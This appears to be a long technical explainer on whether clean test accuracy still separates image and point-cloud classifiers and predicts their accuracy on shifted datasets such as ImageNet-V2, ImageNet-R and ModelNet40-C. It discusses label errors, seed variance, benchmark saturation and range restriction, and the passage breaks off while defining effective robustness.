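# Does clean benchmark accuracy still tell vision models apart and predict their accuracy on shifted data?

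## Clean accuracy, shifted data and how the two are compared

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Almost all of today's classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on large collections of labelled pictures, with an algorithm that adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. A network can score well on its training pictures by memorising them, so researchers grade it on a held-out test set, which contains labelled pictures from the same source that were not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of these pictures that the network labels correctly, and researchers usually rank vision models by it.

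*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) treats a test set as a sample from an unknown distribution of labelled images. The classifier's error rate on the test set is then an estimate of its error rate on new images from that distribution. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in this estimate is about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence.

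As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*, this reassurance covers only new data from exactly the same distribution. In practice, people run classifiers on pictures from another country, a later year or a different camera. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. The model's shifted accuracy is the share of correct answers it gives on such shifted data. Most papers call clean accuracy "in-distribution" (ID) accuracy and shifted accuracy "out-of-distribution" (OOD) accuracy.

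### Corruptions and natural shifts

Shifted test data is either a corruption or a natural shift. A corruption is made by altering existing test items, as when a program draws fog over a test photograph of a lighthouse. A natural shift is made by collecting new items, such as new photographs of lighthouses, and leaving them unaltered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make this distinction between modified and unmodified images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

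The division between corruptions and natural shifts also applies to point clouds, the sets of 3D coordinates that laser scanners and depth cameras produce. For example, deleting the points that would be hidden from the scanner's position is a corruption, while replacing computer-designed chairs with scans of real chairs is a natural shift.

A defect's source, rather than its appearance, determines whether it counts as a corruption or a natural shift. Blur added by a program is a corruption, while a photograph that was blurry when taken is a natural shift. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to check whether artificial blur is a fair substitute for real blur.

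A corruption has an exact definition and an adjustable strength, and every altered item has a clean version with the same label, so a fall in accuracy can only come from the alteration. But the choice of alterations relies on guesses about what goes wrong in the world. Natural shifts don't require such guesses, but they change many things at once. A real scan of a chair can combine sensor noise, missing parts and an unfamiliar style of chair, making it hard to tell which caused an error.

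### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on images comes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. Its standard test data are 50,000 photographs, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes them. These are formally the "validation set", but most researchers test on them, and the two names have become interchangeable. Several shifted test sets reuse ImageNet's categories:

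- **ImageNet-V2** is an attempt to repeat the original collection. Recht and colleagues went back to Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period, had crowd workers check them in the same way, and kept 10,000. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.
- **ImageNet-C** comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), to the original test photographs at five severities each.
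- **ImageNet-A** holds 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 of the categories. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived this filter, and the team picked 80 of those by hand.
- **ImageNet-R** holds 30,000 renditions of 200 categories: paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos, origami. The people who built ImageNet had told their annotators to leave such pictures out.
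- **ImageNet-Sketch**, which *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, has 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 categories. Where a search found fewer than 50 good ones, flipped and rotated copies fill the gap.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. A chair, for example, may lie on its side on a bed. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Performance on the shared categories dropped by 40–45%.

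CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with ten categories of very small pictures and 10,000 test images. Its pictures come from a larger collection named Tiny Images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) chose it for a replication partly because anyone could draw new images from that collection. The result was CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 new images; CIFAR-10.2 is a later replication. CINIC-10 keeps the ten labels and fills them with pictures from ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart of ImageNet-C, with the same 15 corruptions and five severities. Scores on CIFAR-10-C need checking because some papers test only part of it. For instance, *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses only severity 5 to save computation.

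The standard benchmark for 3D objects is ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Software usually samples 1,024 points from the surface of each model. Two corrupted versions have similar names, ModelNet-C and ModelNet40-C. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) introduces ModelNet-C, which breaks real-world damage down into seven elementary operations: scaling, rotating, jittering, and adding or dropping points either everywhere or in local clusters. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ModelNet40-C, which has 15 corruptions, including an occlusion computed from the original shape by ray tracing. Both versions use five severity levels, except that occlusion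 uses five viewing angles instead.

ScanObjectNN is the naturally shifted dataset. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built it by cutting 2,902 objects in 15 categories out of scans of real rooms. They tested six networks trained on ModelNet40's clean CAD shapes on ScanObjectNN's objects from the 11 categories that the two datasets share, and none reached 50% accuracy.

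### One dot per model

Testing whether clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy requires many models, because one model's drop in accuracy is little evidence either way. Researchers usually follow the procedure of Miller and colleagues. They train a varied set of models on the same data, measure each on a clean and a shifted test set, and plot each model as a dot, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. A dot on the diagonal represents a model that lost no accuracy under the shift. Most dots lie below the diagonal, and researchers use the pattern they form to judge how well clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy.

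On ImageNet-V2 they form nearly a straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted

shifted accuracy = 1.11 × clean accuracy − 20.2 points.

ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, has a clean accuracy of 78.3%. At that clean accuracy, the line gives 66.7% on the shifted data, and the measured figure was 67.0%. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as how far a model's accuracy on shifted data is above or below a line of this kind, fitted to ordinary models.

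The plot is fair only if both axes cover the same categories. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the ordinary test photographs when choosing among all 1,000 categories, but only 7.9% when the test covers just the 200 categories of ImageNet-R. Comparing ImageNet-R accuracy with the 1,000-category figure would therefore mix up a change in style with a change in task difficulty. To avoid this, Taori and colleagues restrict the clean test set to the categories in the shifted set.

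Two numbers commonly sum up how orderly the dots are. R² measures how closely they follow a straight line. One fits the line that makes the squared vertical distances from the dots as small as possible, and then compares what is left with the spread of the dots around their average height:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average).

An R² of 1 means that every dot lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average every time. R² doesn't show whether the line rises or falls. For example, *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) reports an R² of 0.792 between the ordinary accuracy of networks and a "characteristic scale" that describes their response to shrunken images. The underlying correlation is −0.890, so the characteristic scale falls as accuracy rises.

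The Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, leaves distances aside and looks only at order. One ranks the models by clean accuracy, ranks them again by shifted accuracy, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each model. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

If two neighbours in a ranking of five models swap places and the rest stay put, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Complete agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. *STAMP* (2026) uses ρ to compare 27 ImageNet models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The measure suits anyone who wants to pick the best model from a list and doesn't care how far ahead it is. But a swap between two models a tenth of a point apart lowers ρ exactly as much as a swap between neighbours ten points apart, so ρ can be low just because the models have very similar accuracy.

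### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight-line fit can predict values outside that range. On CIFAR-10.1, the fit of Recht and colleagues has a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7 points. It works well for the models they tested, which all had clean accuracies above 80%, but it would predict a shifted accuracy of about −5% for a model with a clean accuracy of 40%.

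Miller and colleagues avoid this by drawing both axes on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the inverse of the normal distribution function: the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2, and the ends of the scale run off to minus and plus infinity. A straight line on these axes,

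probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(clean accuracy) + b,

always translates back into an accuracy between 0% and 100%. The scale also spreads out the top of the range. The step from 98% to 99% takes up about eleven times as much room as the step from 50% to 51%, and that seems right, since the former halves the number of errors while the latter hardly changes it.

The practical argument for probit axes is that Miller and colleagues found the linear trends substantially more precise on them than on plain axes. Taori and colleagues use the closely related logit scale, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Because R² depends on the axes used to compute it, values from different scales are not strictly comparable.

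### Scores for corrupted data

A corruption benchmark yields a long list of error rates for each model, 75 of them on ImageNet-C. A plain average would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead measure each corruption against the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, the network that started the current era of image recognition in 2012. For a corruption c, let E(c,s) be the error of the model under test at severity s, and R(c,s) that of the reference. The corruption error is

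CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] ÷ [R(c,1) + … + R(c,5)],

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all corruptions. Lower is better. Here is an invented case with two corruptions:

| Corruption | Model's errors, severity 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | Reference's errors (%) | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 35, 45, 60, 75, 89 | 304 | 50, 65, 80, 90, 95 | 380 | 80% |
| Brightness | 24, 26, 29, 33, 44 | 156 | 44, 46, 50, 56, 64 | 260 | 60% |

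The mCE is (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70%. Noise causes about twice as many errors as brightness, yet both count equally.

AlexNet, the reference model, has an mCE of 100% by definition, and a higher mCE is worse. SqueezeNet makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean ImageNet photographs (41.8% against 43.5%) but has an mCE of 104.4%. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%. Ren and colleagues use the same formula for ModelNet-C, but with DGCNN, a point-cloud network, as the reference, so their values can't be compared with those on ImageNet-C. Sun and colleagues report plain error rates for ModelNet40-C.

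Since mCE depends on total errors, a model can improve it just by becoming more accurate everywhere. The retention ratio, which is shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is meant to remove that effect. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-50 scores 76.0% on clean ImageNet and 38.8% on ImageNet-C, a ratio of 51%. However, a model can have a higher ratio than another while being less accurate on both test sets.

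The ratio also goes by several names. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, call it relative performance under corruption and report it beside the raw scores, but they rank models by raw performance on corrupted images. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) calls it "effective robustness" and notes that Taori and colleagues used the term differently. Readers of recent papers therefore have to check whether "effective robustness" means a ratio or a distance from a line.

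### Two separate questions

By 2019 there was reason to doubt that clean accuracy on ModelNet40 could still rank the leading models. Uy and colleagues noted that year that several of the best methods were within one point of each other, or about 25 of the 2,468 test objects. Ren and colleagues later saw successive designs level off at around 94%. A benchmark in this state is saturated, meaning that its leading scores are too close together to rank the leading models reliably.

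Miller and colleagues showed that clean accuracy often predicts shifted accuracy, with models falling close to a line when the two are plotted against each other. They named this pattern accuracy on the line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls it a useful heuristic for choosing a model but says it fails on some benchmarks.

Clean accuracy can predict accuracy on shifted data without telling the models apart, and the reverse can also happen. In the ImageNet-V2 data, nearly all models from 21% to 83% clean accuracy lie close to a line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on the new photographs. The relation holds at the very top too, but the clean scores there are too close for it to help. Two related networks, PNASNet and NASNet, scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old photographs and 72.2% each on the new ones. Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet-C figures show the opposite case, in which clean scores separate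 two compact vision transformers well enough but rank them in the wrong order for corrupted images. Swin-T beats DeiT-S by 81.3% to 79.9% on clean images and loses to it by 55.4% to 58.1% on corrupted ones.

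## Why high scores stop separating models

The best ImageNet accuracies are now just above 90%. In Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a May 2026 leaderboard of 22 models, CoCa ranks first with 91.00%, ahead of ViT-G/14 with 90.45% and EVA-02-L with 90.06%. The highest accuracy has hardly changed in four years. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, already described the largest models as scoring above 90%.

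When scores are this high, two models can differ by half a point for several reasons, even if neither recognises objects better. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels.

### Too few test items

For a model that classifies a share p of n randomly drawn items correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

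√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors in either direction. The margin is about ±1.0 percentage point for a model that scores 93.5% on ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects, and about ±0.3 points for one that scores 88% on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs.

If two models near 93.5% faced separate samples of 2,468 objects, the margin for the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or ±1.4 points. But both models classify the same objects, so a sample that happens to be easy raises both scores. Objects that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference. Only the disputed objects count, those on which exactly one model is right. If these make up a share D of the test set and the models are equally good, each disputed object is like a coin toss between them, and the standard error of the difference is

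√(D ÷ n).

With D at 5%, the margin on ModelNet40 is about ±0.9 point. The two models then disagree on 123 objects, and the better model has to be right on at least 73 of them for the gap to exceed the margin. Two versions of one network may disagree on fewer objects, which shrinks the margin. Still, at D = 5%, separating models a quarter of a point apart would take about 31,000 objects, more than twelve times as many as ModelNet40 has.

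ImageNet has enough photographs to separate its top models. The same 5% gives a margin of ±0.2 points, and CoCa's lead of 0.55 points over ViT-G/14 exceeds even the unpaired margin of about 0.4. So sampling error explains much of the crowding on ModelNet40 but not the crowding at the top of ImageNet. The formulas assume that nobody chose the models by their scores on the same test items. Years of testing on the same photographs make that assumption less plausible, which is why Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets.

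### Wrong and ambiguous labels

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each category by name and asked annotators whether each photograph showed that category. An annotator shown a school bus and asked whether it is a "passenger car" may well say yes. Photographs of several objects also got only one label, usually the search term used to find them.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) showed annotators the alternative labels side by side. They collected label proposals from 19 models and kept those from six, which together covered 97.1% of the labels that experts had chosen for 256 trial photographs. They left the original label unchanged where the models all agreed with it, and had five crowd workers judge the proposals for each of the other 24,889 photographs. This produced 57,553 "reassessed labels" (ReaL) for 46,837 photographs, and the team dropped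 the 3,163 photographs left without a label. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels.

Among the less accurate half of the models that Beyer and colleagues compared, each additional point of accuracy on the original ImageNet labels went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, but among the more accurate half it went with only 0.51. The category "desktop computer" illustrates a likely reason. Its photographs nearly always also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too, so a model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the leading models matched it 71.1% of the time, because they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's procedure tends to favour.

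Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for labels that are plainly wrong. Their algorithm flagged 5,440 photographs whose labels were unlikely according to a ResNet-50's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each one. For 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the whole set, fewer than three workers agreed with the label. Experts then examined a sample of photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found label problems in 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, the original label was right but a second label was too.

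Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 models practically unchanged. But on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers agreed on a different label, the ranking largely reversed. NASNet fell from 1st place by the old labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small and dated network, rose from last to first. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because the workers chose replacement labels from a ResNet-50's guesses, which favours networks that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to 2nd.

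Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake made by a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 89.5%. They used a subset with several labels per photograph, which *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes as a class-balanced 40% of the test photographs. The model scored 96.3% on this subset, with 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers decided that 298 of these were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels, which raised the score to 97.9%. About 40% of the 378 real mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the categories, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. The model could still improve, but it was obviously wrong on only about 150 of 20,000 photographs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, likewise puts the leading models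 above 95% on revised label sets.

In the most thorough audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch, working through groups of related categories and drawing a box around every object that stood out at first sight. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet category. The table compares seven image classifiers on the remaining 48,114 photographs.

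| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Rank | Accuracy, new labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 1 | 91.38% | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 2 | 90.52% | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 3 | 88.23% | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 4 | 88.99% | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 5 | 87.69% | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 6 | 88.43% | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 7 | 87.86% | 6 |

The gap between first and seventh place shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.7, and the models below second place change order. Some of the shrinkage comes from the scoring, which now accepts any of several labels. The new order is also open to question, because the three SigLIP models, which learned by matching web images to their captions, gain the most, and the annotators saw suggestions from a model of the same general kind as they worked. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions may nudge people towards certain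 labels.

Wrong labels would be a lesser problem if they hurt all models equally. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. Let a be a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs and m the share of wrong labels that it happens to reproduce. Its measured accuracy is then

(1 − e) × a + e × m.

A perfect classifier that never reproduced a wrong label would have a = 1 and m = 0. With 11% of labels wrong, it would score at most 89%, which is below the current leaders. Its actual score would be lower, because in photographs of several objects it would have to guess which one the label refers to. The leaders can only have passed 90% by reproducing some of the errors. Networks can learn these errors because they are systematic, so a mistake that annotators made repeatedly in the test photographs is likely to appear in the training photographs too.

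*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating m. On the 31,250 photographs in 625 relabelled categories, EVA-02 is right on 90.13% by the old labels and 90.04% by the new ones, but on only 84.37% by both. So on about 5.8% of the photographs, its answer matches the old label but is wrong by the new ones. That is about 60% of the photographs whose old label was wrong and for which a correct one exists. For GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model that was not trained specifically on ImageNet's labels, the figure is about 38%.

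Differences in m of this size can reverse a ranking. In an invented example where 10% of the labels are wrong, model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled photographs and reproduces 40% of the wrong labels, while model B is right on 94% and reproduces 60%. A scores 89.5% and B scores 90.6%, although A is the better classifier.

As models improve, wrong labels also make up a larger share of their remaining errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 103 classifiers on the ImageNet test photographs and compared their failures with the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but the share was 28% among the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers got wrong. A benchmark builder would hope for those 1,892 to be correctly labelled photographs of a single object, but only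 11% were.

Better labels do not easily solve this problem, because careful people disagree about them. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, but Guo found that ReaL and the new relabelling agree for only 86% of photographs on whether the original label is right. The remaining 14% is large compared with the half-point gaps between the leading models.

The shifted test sets also contain wrong labels. ImageNet-C inherits its labels from ImageNet. For the others, Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed, counted how often both contradicted the label, and subtracted the rate at which such agreement is mistaken on ImageNet itself. This gives at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs, 433 among ImageNet-A's 7,500 and 2,861 among ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889. The method assumes that the two models are no more likely to be wrong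 together on shifted images than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for a set like ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because a network failed on them. But in Guo's study, a human annotator who worked without seeing the labels found a higher error rate for ImageNet-A, 10% (95% interval 5% to 16%), compared with at least 5.8% by Volkov's method.

### Random seeds and training recipes

A network's accuracy depends partly on its random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's initial values and the order of the training pictures. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, 50 seeds for a ResNet-50 gave accuracies from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Picard thinks the ImageNet figures understate the spread, because all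 50 runs started from the same pre-trained network and only the final layer began from random values.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether some random seeds produce better networks by training one network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

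This happens because the runs make nearly independent errors. Each borderline picture has some probability of being misclassified in any run, and a lucky run classifies more of them correctly. If the errors were fully independent, the standard deviation of the test scores would be 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in the networks' accuracy on the whole distribution is about one-twentieth of the variance in their test scores. Differences in clean test scores between seeds are therefore mostly a form of sampling error, and publishing the best of several runs raises the score without improving the model.

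Jordan found that runs of the same recipe do differ in true accuracy when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Two runs can then be equally accurate on clean data but differ on shifted data, and a clean test set of any size would not reveal this. Other properties can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness, which is how often one can prove that small changes to the input won't change the answer.

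A few seeds are not enough to rank models with close scores. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of a model on a fixed split of ImageNet-R, with three seeds each. Two variants averaged 85.27% and 85.17%. The 95% interval for the 0.10-point difference runs from −0.62 to +0.82 points, so the data are compatible with either variant being clearly better. Repeating runs on the same items also doesn't measure how much the scores depend on which items were chosen. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, reports deviations across seeds below half a point and warns against using them to judge whether two models differ, because item sampling is the larger source of uncertainty.

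Training recipes affect scores much more than seeds do. A recipe includes how long to train, how fast to adjust the network and how to distort the training pictures. The original ResNet-50 scored about 76.1% on ImageNet. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the network's design, updated the recipe and reached 80.4% without extra data. The retrained network's gain on ImageNet is real. But when a paper trains a new design with a modern recipe and compares it with an old design's published score, a four-point gain from the recipe can be mistaken for an effect of the design. That distinction matters a great deal when choosing between two designs, though hardly at all when choosing between two finished models.

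### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure saturation. It covers 60 language-model benchmarks and excludes any that involve images, so its results apply to vision only by analogy.

They call a benchmark saturated when two conditions hold: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and those scores approach the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. To put a number on saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a test set of n items and compute

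SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ √n),

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE,

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. At 0.7, the first and fifth models' scores are about 0.6 standard errors apart.

The index uses √n where the ordinary formula has n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise always appear unsaturated. For the top three ImageNet scores on Codesota's list, a three-model version of the index is 0.89, close to "very high", but with n in place of √n it is practically zero. The two versions rank the 60 benchmarks similarly (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five categories. The index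 is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the benchmarks' properties together, age and test set size predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with larger test sets were less so. But the age trend is not statistically significant on its own, with the share of saturated benchmarks rising only from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five. The result for test set size is also weaker than it appears, because size is part of the index, so a larger test set automatically lowers the index even if the scores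 stay the same. This reflects a real advantage of large test sets, but one that the standard error already describes.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which accounts for most of the gap. Citation counts did not significantly predict saturation after adjustment for age. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation, but with only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, their sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

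If a benchmark is sound and models have mastered its task, their scores should converge, so saturation doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark has failed. The ImageNet audits suggest that the leading models have mastered most of the task, and that the remaining differences between their scores are hard to separate from faults in the labels.

### Correlation within a narrow band

Crowded scores also make it harder to tell whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data. The correlation between the two depends on how widely the models' clean accuracies are spread, so comparing only the leading models lowers it even if the underlying relation is unchanged. This effect is known as range restriction.

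To see why, suppose that shifted accuracy equals a straight-line function of clean accuracy plus some scatter. Let r be the correlation across the full set of models, and measure shifted accuracy in units that make its variance 1. The line then accounts for r² of that variance and the scatter for 1 − r². Now keep only models from a narrower band, so that the standard deviation of their clean accuracies is u times what it was. The line's share shrinks to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is therefore

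r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the full-range correlation is 0.95 and the band has a tenth of the original spread, the correlation within the band is 0.095 ÷ √(0.0975 + 0.0090), or about 0.29. The share of variation explained by the line (R²) falls from 90% to 8%.

| Full-range correlation | Half the spread (u = 0.5) | A fifth (u = 0.2) | A tenth (u = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
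| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The formula assumes that the line is straight and that the scatter is equally wide everywhere. If the dots lie closer to the line at the top, the correlation falls less than the formula predicts. Sampling error weakens the correlation further, because it makes up more of the differences in measured clean accuracy within a narrow band.

A low correlation among leading models is therefore poor evidence that the relation between clean and shifted accuracy no longer holds. The slope of the line and the width of the scatter around it are better evidence, because restricting the range of clean accuracy does not systematically change either. If the leaders have the same slope as the full set of models and no wider scatter, clean accuracy still predicts their shifted accuracy equally well, but their clean scores are too close together for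 the prediction to rank them.

In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ResNet-50s whose main training used no labels and differed in method. Across all twelve, clean accuracy ranges from 66.5% to 75.1%, and its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 0.99. Among the four with clean accuracies between 72.8% and 73.2%, the correlation is −0.5. These four score between 59.6% and 59.8% on ImageNet-V2, about where the overall trend puts them, and the order within such a small group is a matter of chance.

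On the renditions in ImageNet-R, however, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy is only 0.67 across the twelve networks, and it vanishes among the top seven. DINO and SwAV, first and second on clean photographs, come 7th and 8th on renditions. MoCo trails DINO by 0.7 points on clean photographs but leads it by 24.4% to 18.9% on renditions. With 30,000 images, that 5.5-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. More precise clean scores would not have predicted it, because networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differ in how well they recognise renditions.

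## Surveys of many image classifiers

Since 2018, several groups have tested large collections of image classifiers on clean and shifted data to see how closely the two accuracies are correlated. The first surveys found a very strong correlation. Later surveys covered more kinds of shift and found many cases where the correlation was weak or absent.

### Rebuilt test sets

By 2018 researchers had spent years choosing network designs by their accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. This can inflate scores, because if researchers try enough designs, some will do well on those images by luck, and researchers tend to publish the lucky ones. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* tested for it with new images, and Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet a year later.

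Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2. These drops alone don't prove overfitting, because the new pictures may be harder. If overfitting were the cause, the newest designs should lose the most accuracy, since they follow the most years of selection, and gains among the top-ranked models should be smaller on the new pictures than on the original test sets.

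The models kept almost the same order on the new test images, and the more accurate ones lost less accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on ImageNet-V2. On the fitted ImageNet line, a model with 60% clean accuracy loses 13.6 points and a model with 80% loses 11.4. If the original scores were inflated equally for all models, this comparison wouldn't reveal it, but the ranking wouldn't change either.

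People do about equally well on the old and new pictures, so the new ones are harder mainly for networks. Miller and colleagues tested whether this is because training on CIFAR-10 makes networks rely on quirks of that dataset. They used networks trained only on ImageNet to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten categories, without further training. These networks also did worse on the new pictures, but their line lay closer to the diagonal than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks in general.

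### Effective and relative robustness

If clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a technique can raise shifted accuracy just by making a network more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues found that many papers had nevertheless cited higher shifted accuracy as proof of robustness. To separate robustness from general improvement, they ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models include 78 with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 built with some robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions include seven natural shifts as well as many corruptions and deliberate attacks.

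The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its clean accuracy, acc₂ is its shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts for a clean accuracy of x. (This ρ is unrelated to the rank correlation.) Taori and colleagues fitted β to the 78 ordinary models as a straight line on logit axes,

logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b,

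so an ordinary model has an effective robustness close to zero.

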